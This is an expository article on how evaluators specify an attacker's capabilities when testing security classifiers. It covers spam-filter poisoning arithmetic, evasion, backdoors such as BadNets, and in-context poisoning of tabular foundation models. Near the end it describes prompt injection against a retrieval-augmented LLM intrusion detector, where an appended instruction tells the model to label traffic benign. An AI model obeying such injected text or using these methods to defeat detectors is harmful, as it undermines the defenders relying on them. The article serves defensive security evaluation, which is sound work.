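# Specifying an Attacker's Capabilities When Evaluating the Security of a Classifier

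## What does an evaluator have to decide about the attacker?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Security classifiers, such as spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors, separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones. They differ from most other classifiers in that somebody gains when they fail, and that person can often alter the data. To evaluate how well such a classifier withstands attack, an evaluator has to assume what the attacker can change in the data and by how much. A capability specification states that assumption explicitly.

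Suppose an organisation trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used this set-up to attack SpamBayes, a popular filter at the time. In its simplest form, such a filter splits each email into words and records whether each word in its vocabulary occurs. These yes-or-no values are the email's features, and the list of them is its feature vector, $\mathbf{x}$. Each training email also has a label $y$, either M (malicious, here spam) or L (legitimate).

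Training means working out, from the 10,000 labelled examples, a rule that predicts the label from the features. SpamBayes begins by giving each word $w$ a raw spam score:

$$P_S(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the fraction of spam training emails that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the fraction of legitimate ones that do. With 5,000 of each class, the score is simply the share of spam among the emails containing $w$, so a word found in 90 spam emails and 10 legitimate ones scores 0.9. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, combines the scores of the most telling words in a new email, and compares the result with a threshold. (SpamBayes in fact has two thresholds and returns "unsure" for anything in between. Two classes are enough here.)

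The evaluator measures the filter on test data, which consists of labelled emails that played no part in training. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports test results for a text-message filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The filter classified 485 legitimate messages and 66 spam messages correctly, flagged 2 legitimate messages and missed 5 spam messages. Its overall accuracy was 98.7%, but it missed 7% of the spam and flagged only 0.4% of the legitimate messages. The evaluator should report the two error rates separately because attackers usually want one kind of error. A spammer wants false negatives, while a firm that hopes to keep a rival's bid out of a customer's inbox wants false positives.

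### The stationarity assumption

Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and the data the classifier processes in operation follow the same probability distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) explain in *The security of machine learning* that this assumption is useful because future emails are unavailable at training time. The learning algorithm minimises its errors on the training emails instead, which works if future emails come from the same source.

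Cross-validation, the standard way to estimate a classifier's future performance, depends on the same assumption. The evaluator splits the 10,000 emails into ten parts of 1,000, trains on nine parts, tests on the tenth, repeats this until every part has been the test set once, and averages the results. Because all ten parts come from one collection, the average is a good estimate of how the filter will do on more email of the same kind, but it doesn't measure how the filter will do on kinds of email that the collection lacks.

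One way to attack a classifier is to change the test data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who learns that "cheap" counts against a message and writes "che4p" instead. It also describes a larger shift in 2006, when spammers began putting their text in attached images, which left text-based filters with no words to score.

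The other way to attack a filter is to change its training data, which is possible whenever the organisation retrains the filter on incoming mail. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues imagined a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it learns to accept the harmless one, it will also accept the spam.

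The score formula shows how few poisoned emails it can take to push a word's score in the opposite direction, towards spam. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of the 5,000 legitimate training emails and in no spam, so its raw score is 0. The attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, and the organisation adds them to the training set as spam. The word now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, or 1.98%, and still in only 0.2% of the legitimate ones, so its score becomes $0.0198/(0.0198+0.002)$, or about 0.91. Nelson and colleagues put an entire English dictionary into each attack email, which raises the scores of many rare words at once, and found that 101 such emails left the filter of little use to most people.

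Email also changes without any attacker, as topics and vocabulary drift. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, distinguish this drift from attacks. An evaluator studying drift mainly asks how quickly the classifier recovers after a change, whereas one evaluating security has to find the damaging changes before the classifier is deployed. Their spam experiment gives good evidence that ordinary testing will not find those changes. They compared eight filters (two learning methods, each with four vocabulary sizes) that performed almost identically on unaltered test email, so those results gave no reason to prefer any one of them. When they simulated a spammer who changes a few words in every spam message, the eight degraded at very different rates, and a logistic regression filter with a 20,000-word vocabulary clearly outlasted the others.

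### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

Since the attack has not happened yet, the evaluator has to assume one and see what it would do. Biggio and colleagues describe the assumed attacker in four parts.

The goal is the kind of error or leak the attacker wants, on one chosen email or on many. The evaluator expresses this as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. Knowledge is how much the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters and the classifier's responses to trial inputs. Capability is the attacker's control over training and test data. If the attacker is assumed to be rational, the strategy is the change to the data that best serves the goal, given the attacker's knowledge and capability.

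Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, put the scheme into one line for an attack on a single input $\mathbf{x}$. In simplified notation, the attacker solves:

$$\max_{a\in S}\; G(a;\,\mathbf{x},\hat f)$$

The attacker's capability determines the set $S$ of manipulations it can choose from. The attacker searches $S$ for the manipulation $a$ with the greatest gain $G$ against $\hat f$, the classifier as the attacker believes it to be. The attacker's objective defines $G$. If the evaluator makes $S$ too small, even the worst attack in it will be mild, and almost any classifier will look secure.

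The search is easy if the filter adds up word weights and the spammer knows them. The spammer goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, disguising those that count towards spam and inserting those that count against it, until they reach the limit on changes.

Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, an observed attack does not determine the attacker's capability, so past attacks can't replace the evaluator's assumption about it. However any two of the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective are fixed, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. For example, a spammer who always changes ten words may be unable to change more, or may be able to change fifty but find that the advertisement stops selling after ten. The emails look the same in both cases, but the two spammers would respond differently to a better filter.

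The result has limits. In synthetic tests with a polynomial classifier, which is more complex than a linear one, the same researchers recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost perfectly, but knowledge much less well. They assumed throughout that the defender already knew the general form of the attacker. Even for linear classifiers, a defence built on an inferred attacker can work well when parts of the inference are wrong. But inferring an attacker requires observed attacks, and an evaluator testing a new filter before deployment has none.

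### The four capability questions

An evaluator specifies the attacker's capability by answering four questions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues word them most clearly. They ask the questions about class priors and controlled samples separately for training and test data, because an attacker may treat the two differently. The table gives two sets of answers for the spam filter. The first describes evasion, in which a spammer alters messages so that the trained filter misses them. The second describes the poisoning attack with 101 emails.

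| Question | Evasion, after Biggio and colleagues | Poisoning, after Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker change training data, test data or both? | Test data only | Training data only |
| Can the attacker shift the class priors, and how far? | No | Slightly, by adding spam |
| Which samples, and how many, can the attacker control in each class? | Every spam email, no legitimate ones | 101 added emails, all labelled spam |
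| Which features can the attacker change, and how? | Any word, up to $n_{\max}$ words per email | Any word in the body, but not the headers |

An exploratory attack leaves training untouched, while a causative attack influences what the classifier learns. Even for the same filter, a good result against one attacker is very weak evidence of how well it will do against the other.

Several of these answers are debatable choices. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attack emails always enter training as spam, so their attacker lacks label control, the power to choose the label recorded for a training sample. They acknowledge that an attacker who could get emails recorded as legitimate might do more damage.

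### Notation for data under attack

A specification has to end up as numbers before anyone can test with it. Biggio and colleagues treat each email as a random draw of a label $Y$ and a feature vector $\mathbf{X}$, and split the joint distribution in two:

$$p(\mathbf{X},Y)=p(Y)\,p(\mathbf{X}|Y)$$

The first factor, $p(Y)$, is the class prior, the share of emails in each class before anyone looks at their words. $p(\mathrm{M})$ is 0.5 for the example filter and was about 0.13 in the text-message test set above. The second factor, $p(\mathbf{X}|Y)$, describes what emails in a given class look like.

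The subscript on a distribution shows which data it describes. The emails the evaluator has collected follow $p_{\mathcal{D}}$, the training data follow $p_{\rm tr}$ and the test data follow $p_{\rm ts}$. Under stationarity, all three have the same class prior and the same class-conditional distributions. An attack makes $p_{\rm tr}$, $p_{\rm ts}$ or both differ from $p_{\mathcal{D}}$.

Usually the attacker reaches only some of the samples, so the framework adds a marker $A$ to each one. $A=\mathrm{T}$ (true) means that the attacker inserted or modified the sample, which makes it an attack sample, and $A=\mathrm{F}$ (false) means that the attacker left it alone. Each class then becomes a mixture:

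$$p(\mathbf{X}|Y)=p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A{=}\mathrm{T})\,p(A{=}\mathrm{T}|Y)+p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A{=}\mathrm{F})\,p(A{=}\mathrm{F}|Y)$$

The untouched part keeps its original distribution, $p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A{=}\mathrm{F})=p_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathbf{X}|Y)$. The weight $p(A{=}\mathrm{T}|Y)$ is the fraction of a class that the attacker controls. (The 2014 paper also glosses it as the probability that an attack sample belongs to the class, which reads the conditional backwards. The equations need the first meaning.)

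The evasion column of the table becomes $p_{\rm ts}(A{=}\mathrm{T}|\mathrm{M})=1$ and $p_{\rm ts}(A{=}\mathrm{T}|\mathrm{L})=0$, with $p_{\rm tr}=p_{\mathcal{D}}$. In the poisoning column, 101 of the 5,101 training spam emails are attack samples, so $p_{\rm tr}(A{=}\mathrm{T}|\mathrm{M})\approx0.02$, and the prior $p_{\rm tr}(\mathrm{M})$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.505.

The joint distribution of label, marker and features is the product $p(Y)\,p(A|Y)\,p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A)$. The answer to the second question determines the prior $p(Y)$, and the answer to the third determines $p(A|Y)$. The answer to the fourth determines what attack samples can look like, which is the attacker's part of $p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A)$. The answer to the first determines whether the evaluator has to specify these factors for training data, test data or both. The evaluator then draws from the three factors in order to produce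 the data sets for the evaluation.

The assumption that email the attacker does not modify will stay the same is convenient, but doubtful over a long period. Biggio and colleagues allow the evaluator to replace it with a distribution that changes over time.

### Where the framework came from

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, using an intrusion detector as its example. The first axis, influence, separates causative from exploratory attacks. The other two describe the attacker's aim: how specific the target is, and whether the attacker wants to slip something past the system or make it unusable. Their 2010 paper turned the taxonomy into a game between attacker and defender, and identified the fraction of training data the attacker controls as an important limit.

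Huang, Joseph and colleagues came closer to a full specification in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). They added attacks on privacy to the taxonomy, and they distinguished an attacker who can insert a few samples with any content from one who can alter many samples, each by a limited amount. They also asked which classes and which features the attacker can affect. For instance, the sender of an email controls its text but not the information that mail relays add on the way.

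The 2014 framework put these limits and the class priors in one list, and tied the list to the distributions above and to a procedure for generating training and test sets. Most earlier security tests were built for a single application and a single attack, which made them hard to reuse. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that, because the framework is more general, it offers only high-level guidance on simulating attacks, and the evaluator still has to find out what a real spammer or intruder can do.

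The scheme is still in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes attackers by knowledge, capabilities and goals, and defines capabilities as the types and quantities of data and features that an attacker can alter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems: control of training data, control of test data, limits on control of labels, control of the model, control of its source code, and the ability to query the model. The 2014 framework counts the ability to query under knowledge. The NIST list is broader than the four questions, but it gives kinds of control without amounts. An evaluator who used only this list would know which data sets to alter, but would still have to choose the priors, the number of attack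 samples and the permitted changes to their features.

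## Can the attacker change the training data, the test data or both?

Anyone who can email an organisation can affect what its spam filter has to classify. The source of the organisation's training emails determines whether they can also affect what the filter learns, and so mount a causative attack as well as an exploratory one. Barreno and colleagues define the difference between the two kinds of attack precisely, using two games between a defender and an attacker.

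### The two games

In both games the defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure $H$, which takes a labelled data set and returns a classifier. This choice covers the algorithm and all its settings. The attacker moves second. In the exploratory game the attacker chooses one procedure, $\alpha_{\rm ts}$, for producing test data. Nobody makes any further choices, and the game runs as follows:

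1. A training set $D_{\rm tr}$ comes from a distribution $p_{\rm tr}$ that the attacker cannot influence.
2. The defender's procedure turns it into a classifier, $f=H(D_{\rm tr})$.
3. The attacker's procedure produces the test distribution, $p_{\rm ts}=\alpha_{\rm ts}(D_{\rm tr},f)$.
4. A test set $D_{\rm ts}$ comes from $p_{\rm ts}$.
5. The defender pays the total cost of the classifier's decisions, $\sum_{(\mathbf{x},y)\in D_{\rm ts}} C(\mathbf{x},f(\mathbf{x}),y)$.

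The function $C$ assigns a loss to each combination of sample, decision and true label. If the attacker wants spam to get through, for example, the loss is high for false negatives.

In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure $\alpha_{\rm tr}$ for the training data. Step 1 then begins with $p_{\rm tr}=\alpha_{\rm tr}$, and steps 2 to 5 are unchanged. The attacker now influences both the classifier and the samples it classifies, which together determine the cost.

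The order of the steps matters for anyone simulating these attacks. By step 3 the classifier exists, so a spammer who knows its word weights can fit each message to them. A poisoner acts before the classifier is trained, so they have to predict which classifier $H$ will produce from the poisoned data. How much of $D_{\rm tr}$ and $f$ a real attacker can see varies with the setting. Barreno and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which both players remember all earlier rounds and try to do well over all rounds combined. This is closer to what happens when an organisation retrains its filter every week, because the attacker can study this week's filter before poisoning the next one.

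### Two misreadings

According to Biggio and colleagues, a causative attack may influence both training and test data, or only training data. The causative attacker therefore also has $\alpha_{\rm ts}$, although the word "causative" suggests an attack on training data alone.

A 2006 attack on Polygraph, a system that learned signatures for malicious network traffic, shows how an attacker can combine changes to the training data and the test data. One of Polygraph's learners looked for features that all the malicious training samples shared. The attacker put irrelevant features into every malicious sample that Polygraph trained on, and the learner made them part of the signature. The attacker then left those features out of later samples, so they no longer matched the signature. Barreno and colleagues list this "red herring" attack as causative.

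Some causative attackers can reach only the training data. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons SpamBayes with emails full of dictionary words has no control over the legitimate emails that the filter later blocks, since other people write those. This suggests, as a rough rule, that an attacker who wants false negatives usually writes the malicious test samples and so can alter them, whereas one who wants false positives usually depends on samples written by others. An evaluator who simulates a poisoning spammer but leaves the test spam unaltered is therefore assuming that someone who can corrupt the filter's training can't also change their own spam, for example by misspelling words.

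In the exploratory game, probing the classifier with trial inputs is only one of the ways in which $\alpha_{\rm ts}$ can get information about $f$. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may not need to probe. The word "exploratory" nevertheless suggests an attacker who does, and the definition that Huang and colleagues gave in 2011 reinforces this impression by mentioning probing as a typical technique.

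Real attackers often use methods that don't require sending trial inputs to the classifier. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to fool it, using simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Since an attacker who poisons the training data may also send trial inputs, the evaluator should specify access to the classifier's responses separately from access to the data.

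### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Recent work mostly calls exploratory attacks evasion and causative attacks poisoning. A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker also changes the test data. In the first one, BadNets (2017), the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so the attacker could get any test image misclassified by adding the patch.

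The six capabilities in the NIST taxonomy relate to these attacks as follows:

| Capability | What it means | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training samples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Test data control | The attacker alters samples given to the deployed model | Evasion, backdoors |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned samples | Clean-label poisoning |
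| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates to a jointly trained model | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning algorithm or a library it uses | Some backdoors |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the predictions | Black-box evasion, many privacy attacks |

The first two rows show which data the attacker can change. The 2014 framework does not cover model control or source code control. A test cannot simulate either one by altering a data set, because the attacker changes the classifier directly.

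Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This is true if "require" means that the attack fails unless the attacker also alters the test sample. A backdoor does nothing until somebody adds the trigger to the sample, whereas an ordinary targeted poisoning attack makes the classifier misclassify an unaltered sample.

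Whether the red herring attack requires control of the test data as well as the training data depends on what counts as normal test data. If normal malicious traffic lacks the irrelevant features, controlling the training data is enough, because the attacker can then go back to sending normal traffic. If normal test data is more of the traffic Polygraph was trained on, the attacker changes the test data by leaving the features out.

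The taxonomy itself describes other attacks in which one party supplies both training and test data. Attackers once sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their other malicious emails through. Detectors that protect industrial control systems can be attacked in a similar way. Operators often retrain them on data from the running plant because the signals drift, and an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that period so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. In both cases, the attacker also chooses the later emails or signals and could disguise them too, though this may not be necessary.

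The statement is also too strong about backdoors. According to the same taxonomy, an attacker who controls the source code can install one without controlling the training data, particularly if the developer outsources training. The statement therefore describes the minimum that typical attacks need, as researchers usually set them up, and is a poor guide to what a particular attacker can do.

### Tracing the data in a real system

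To find out which data an attacker can change in a real system, the evaluator has to trace where the training data came from. Biggio and colleagues define training data to include both the samples collected during design and those collected during operation for retraining. The same email can therefore be test data when a filter classifies it and training data when the organisation later uses it to retrain the filter.

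The original training data needs checking even if nobody retrains the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public data sets used to train large models. A filter trained only once, on a public corpus, may therefore have been trained on an attacker's samples.

Attackers can reach the training data much more easily if the classifier is retrained after release. The taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult to carry out and lists only a few documented cases: Gmail's filter, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and VirusTotal, a service for identifying malware. In all three, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on its continual updates. Three cases are too few to show how common poisoning is, especially as successful poisoning may go unnoticed, but they suggest that evaluators should first check whether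 a system keeps learning from new data after release.

The evaluator should also ask how often the system retrains and how much old data it keeps. Huang and colleagues describe experiments on a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a backbone network and flagged large departures from it, such as denial-of-service attacks. The simulated attacker added traffic along one route during training so that the detector would learn to treat big swings there as normal. When this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% for one week, the detector missed 28% of later denial-of-service attacks, up from 3.67%.

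In a slower version of the attack, the attacker added very little traffic at first and increased the amount every week. Before each retraining, the researchers removed everything the detector had flagged, but growth of 5% or 15% a week still raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks. A test with a single round of training would not show this. Keeping all past data helps the defender. For one family of anomaly detectors, the number of samples an attacker needs then grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the model. However, the detector also adapts less to ordinary change.

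Some systems select their own training data, and an attacker can exploit the selection method to influence that data without access to the training set. Autograph, an early generator of worm signatures, treated machines that scanned the network as infected and derived blocking rules from the traffic they sent. An attacker could deliberately scan the network from a machine, then use it to send packets that resembled legitimate requests to a particular service, so that Autograph would learn to block that service.

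Labelling matters for the same reason. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that users of a personal filter would mislabel their own mail on purpose, but warned that a web-mail provider may have malicious users who do. Users are also more likely to notice and report spam in the inbox than a legitimate email in the spam folder, so the second kind of error can survive into the next training set. With malware, outsiders can often submit files while antivirus signatures determine the labels, so an attacker can control training data without controlling its labels.

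Suppose the organisation with the spam filter retrains it every Friday on the week's mail, and labels an email as spam if the filter flagged it or a user reported it. Outsiders can then add emails to both the training data and the test data, and their emails affect the filter after a delay of up to a week. An attacker who wants to poison the training data has to send the preparatory emails before Friday and the real campaign afterwards. If the organisation instead trains the filter once, on an archive that its staff collected and checked by hand, the evaluator can reasonably assume that the attacker controls only the test data. That assumption would no longer be reasonable if the organisation added a "report spam" button that feeds the training set.

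### Models that read labelled examples when they predict

All of this assumes that training happens before prediction, but the two are harder to separate in tabular foundation models. Developers pretrain these models, mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables. An organisation then gives the model a set of labelled rows, called the context, together with a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label in a single pass without adjusting its parameters. An attacker who changes the context can therefore change the prediction, even though no training takes place at that stage.

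The causative game still fits, with the pretrained model as $H$, the context as $D_{\rm tr}$, and a classifier $f$ that exists only while the model is making a prediction. The NIST taxonomy defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage, which would seem to exclude this case. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, argues that the context takes the place of the training data and classes the attack as targeted poisoning. For an evaluator, classifying attacks by the role of the data makes more sense than classifying them by stage, because the role determines which data set to alter in the test.

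A pure evasion test of these models does not change the context. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker could see the model's weights and context but change only the rows submitted for prediction. On a credit-scoring data set, accuracy on the class under attack fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust conventional model. The researchers also defended a foundation model by gradually replacing the rows in its context with adversarially altered ones, which raised its accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing any weights. This is adversarial training, a standard defence in which the defender trains on attack samples, except that here the samples go into the context instead of a training set.

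Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared attacks on the context with attacks on test rows in the same set-up. They tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, as a conventional comparison. They used two intrusion detection data sets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which contain benign and malicious network traffic. They removed duplicate rows and any feature that could separate the classes almost perfectly by itself. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows, half of them malicious, and 1,000 separate test rows, and they repeated every configuration five times.

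They gave the attacker three ways to manipulate the context:

- In label flipping, the attacker relabels malicious rows as benign.
- In the backdoor attack, the attacker sets a few features of some context rows to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above the mean, and labels those rows benign. The same values then serve as the trigger in malicious test rows.
- In context selection, the attacker can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context, and picks those closest to the opposite class.

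The table gives the results for CIC-IDS2017 first and N-BaIoT second.

| Attack on the context | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 20% | Accuracy on unaltered test rows | 98.9% / 99.6% | 88.2% / 86.9% |
| Backdoor, 10 of 2,000 rows | Malicious rows with trigger classified as benign | 95.9% / 100% | 99.7% / 99.7% |
| Context selection, 20% | Accuracy on unaltered test rows | 99.6% / 99.9% | 99.7% / 99.9% |

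The backdoor was by far the most effective attack, and ordinary testing would have missed it, because even with 20% of the context poisoned, both models classified more than 99.8% of unaltered CIC-IDS2017 rows correctly. Nassiri and colleagues classify it as a context-stage attack, but their attacker also puts the trigger into the test row, so a capability specification for it has to include changes to both the context and the test data. Context selection had no systematic effect, though they tried only one way of choosing rows and warn against generalising from it.

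For evasion, the attacker changed only the test row, by up to 0.5 standard deviations per feature. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate each model's outputs, optimised the changes against the substitute, and compared the result with random noise of the same size. On N-BaIoT, the optimised changes beat noise by up to 54 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5, 51 for TabICL and 52 for XGBoost. On CIC-IDS2017, with the largest changes allowed, noise caused TabICL to misclassify rows almost as often as the optimised changes did, so its high error rate there mostly reflected general fragility.

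These figures come from data that was easy to classify, and all three models were almost perfect on it before any attack. The trigger was an extreme value that a simple range check might catch. The evasion attacker could alter every feature, whether or not the result could occur in real traffic.

In the XGBoost comparison, the backdoor never worked, but the researchers had trained XGBoost on clean data. This result supports their view that the attack works through the context, and it doesn't show how XGBoost would do if trained on the poisoned rows.

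Alparslan ran that kind of comparison with different conventional models and a simpler attack. The attacker knows which row's prediction they want to change, and replaces one row of the context with an exact copy of the target row with the wrong label. Across 30 data sets from many fields, with at most 2,400 rows in the context, one such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of those of TabPFN-3.5, a later version of TabPFN. Three copies reversed nearly all of them. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals. When conventional models were trained on the same poisoned rows, one copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost and 1.8% for logistic regression.

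Foundation models are thus not unusually easy to poison in this way. According to Alparslan, the timing is new. A conventional poisoner has to wait for the next retraining, while a row added to a live context affects the next prediction. The attacker can then delete the row, so an investigator who later examines the table may find nothing wrong. The attacker can also tailor the poison to one test row, such as one they are about to submit.

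This result does not contradict the label-flipping test, in which wrong labels on 5% of the rows left both models at least 99% accurate on CIC-IDS2017. Nassiri and colleagues measured accuracy over all test rows, whereas Alparslan counted only the row under attack and found that performance on the other rows hardly changed. An evaluator who grants the attacker write access to the context but reports only overall accuracy will miss the targeted attack.

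### Detectors that look up reference data

Some recent intrusion detectors have a language model make the decision and give it similar past cases to read. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes each network connection in words, retrieves the five most similar descriptions from a store of 2,000 labelled ones, and asks the language model to classify the new connection. The store serves the same purpose as a training set, and outsiders may be able to write to it if it takes in threat reports from external feeds or shared databases.

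The simulated attacker copied descriptions of attacks, relabelled them as benign and put them back into the store. The researchers tested the detector on 499 connections using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses for each class and averages over the ten classes. The score fell from 0.270 without poison to 0.265 at a poison rate of 1%, 0.225 at 10% and 0.167 at 30%. One or two poisoned entries had no effect. That doesn't contradict Alparslan's result, since these entries were not copies of the connection under test, and the language model received each of them alongside other retrieved cases.

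The experiment shows that this attack route exists, but it gives little indication of how much poisoning would harm a good detector, because the one tested was already weak compared with XGBoost, which scored 0.678 on the same connections. The proposed defence, which moves suspicious entries down the ranking, did not help against heavy poisoning. At a 30% poison rate, the defended system scored 0.154, slightly below the undefended one.

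An attacker who can write to the store can also append an instruction to a stored description, telling the language model to call the connection benign. This attack has no counterpart in a conventional training set. When the model read five descriptions and one contained the instruction, the attack changed between 0.6% and 2.4% of the labels, depending on the wording. When the model read only the altered description, the attack changed between 35% and 55%. An evaluator of such a detector therefore has to specify whether the attacker can write free text into the store or only add labelled records, and how many entries the model reads at once.

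## How far can the attacker shift the class priors?

A capability specification needs separate priors for the malicious class in training, $p_{\rm tr}(\mathrm{M})$, and in testing, $p_{\rm ts}(\mathrm{M})$, because shifting the training prior can alter the classifier itself. Shifting the test prior doesn't alter the classifier, but it changes how many of its alarms are genuine.

### How attacks move the two priors

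Take the training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and suppose the attacker can affect 1,000 emails.

| What the attacker does | Spam | Legitimate | Training prior of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts 1,000 emails that the organisation labels as spam | 6,000 | 5,000 | 54.5% |
| Inserts 1,000 harmless emails that the organisation labels as legitimate | 5,000 | 6,000 | 45.5% |
| Replaces 1,000 legitimate emails with spam | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
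| Relabels 1,000 legitimate emails as spam | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |

Anyone who can send email can attempt an insertion. Replacement requires write access to the stored data, and relabelling requires control over the labels. Relabelling produces the same prior as replacement but changes what the spam class contains, because 1,000 of the 6,000 emails labelled spam are ordinary correspondence. An evaluator who treats relabelling as only a prior shift misses the change in $p_{\rm tr}(\mathbf{X}|\mathrm{M})$.

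An attacker usually raises the test prior by flooding the deployed classifier with malicious samples. If an organisation receives 9,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam emails a day, a spammer who sends 9,000 more spam emails a day raises the spam share from 10% to 53%. The attacker can also lower the test prior by attacking less often, or by hiding a few attacks in a large volume of harmless traffic. If the organisation retrains its filter on incoming mail, the flood later shifts the training prior too.

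The specification should state the volume of attacks along with the prior, because a prior gives only each class's share of the total. If an attacker increases spam from 1,000 to 10,000 emails a day, a filter that still misses 5% of it lets through 500 a day instead of 50.

### What a shifted training prior does to the classifier

A Bayes classifier multiplies the odds of spam in the training set by the evidence from the email's features:

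$$\frac{p(\mathrm{M}|\mathbf{x})}{p(\mathrm{L}|\mathbf{x})}=\frac{p_{\rm tr}(\mathrm{M})}{p_{\rm tr}(\mathrm{L})}\cdot\frac{p_{\rm tr}(\mathbf{x}|\mathrm{M})}{p_{\rm tr}(\mathbf{x}|\mathrm{L})}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common these features are in spam than in legitimate email. If the filter flags an email when its probability of being spam exceeds 0.5, it flags whenever the right-hand side exceeds 1. With 5,000 emails in each class, the prior odds are 1, so the filter flags emails with a likelihood ratio above 1.

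Now the attacker adds 5,000 spam emails with the same mix of words as the existing spam, which requires no careful choice of words. The spam prior rises from 50% to 66.7%, which doubles the prior odds and raises the log-odds by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The filter now flags any email with a likelihood ratio above 0.5. An email with a ratio of 0.8 resembles legitimate mail more than spam, but its spam probability rises from 44% to 62%, so the filter flags it.

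This attack causes false positives. A spammer who wants false negatives has to shift the prior the other way, for instance by getting 5,000 harmless emails into the legitimate class. The threshold on the likelihood ratio then rises to 2, and spam with a ratio of 1.5 is classified as legitimate.

Some classifiers do not use the class priors. The raw word scores in SpamBayes depend on the fraction of each class that contains a word, so 5,000 more spam emails of the usual kind leave them unchanged. Biggio and colleagues similarly observe that changing the priors does not affect the decision rule of a biometric system that combines a face score and a fingerprint score into a likelihood ratio and compares it with a threshold. The priors do matter if the designer chooses the threshold by minimising total errors on data whose prior the attacker has shifted.

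An organisation can also cancel the shift by drawing equal numbers of emails from each class before training. However, the attack samples stay in the spam class, and the balanced filter will flag emails too readily if only 10% of incoming mail is spam. At that prior, a filter makes the fewest errors if it flags only emails whose likelihood ratio exceeds 9.

### What a shifted test prior does to the results

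To measure the effect of a training-prior shift, the evaluator has to retrain the classifier. A test-prior shift needs only arithmetic, provided that the features within each class stay the same. Consider an intrusion detector that catches 95% of attacks (its detection rate) and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate events. Its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)},\qquad \pi=p_{\rm ts}(\mathrm{M})$$

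The table applies this to 100,000 events. The cost column assumes that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack 10.

| Malicious prior | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 98.6% | 5,900 |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% | 99.0% | 1,490 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 99.0% | 1,049 |

The detector is the same in every row. As attacks become rarer, its accuracy rises slightly, but its alarms become nearly useless to the person investigating them. Cost and precision both fall, so the same attack rate can make the detector look good on one measure and bad on the other.

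Axelsson (1999) argued that because attacks are rare, false alarms limit the usefulness of intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, even a detector that catches every attack needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for half its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson calculated a requirement of the same order of magnitude and thought it might be impossible to meet.

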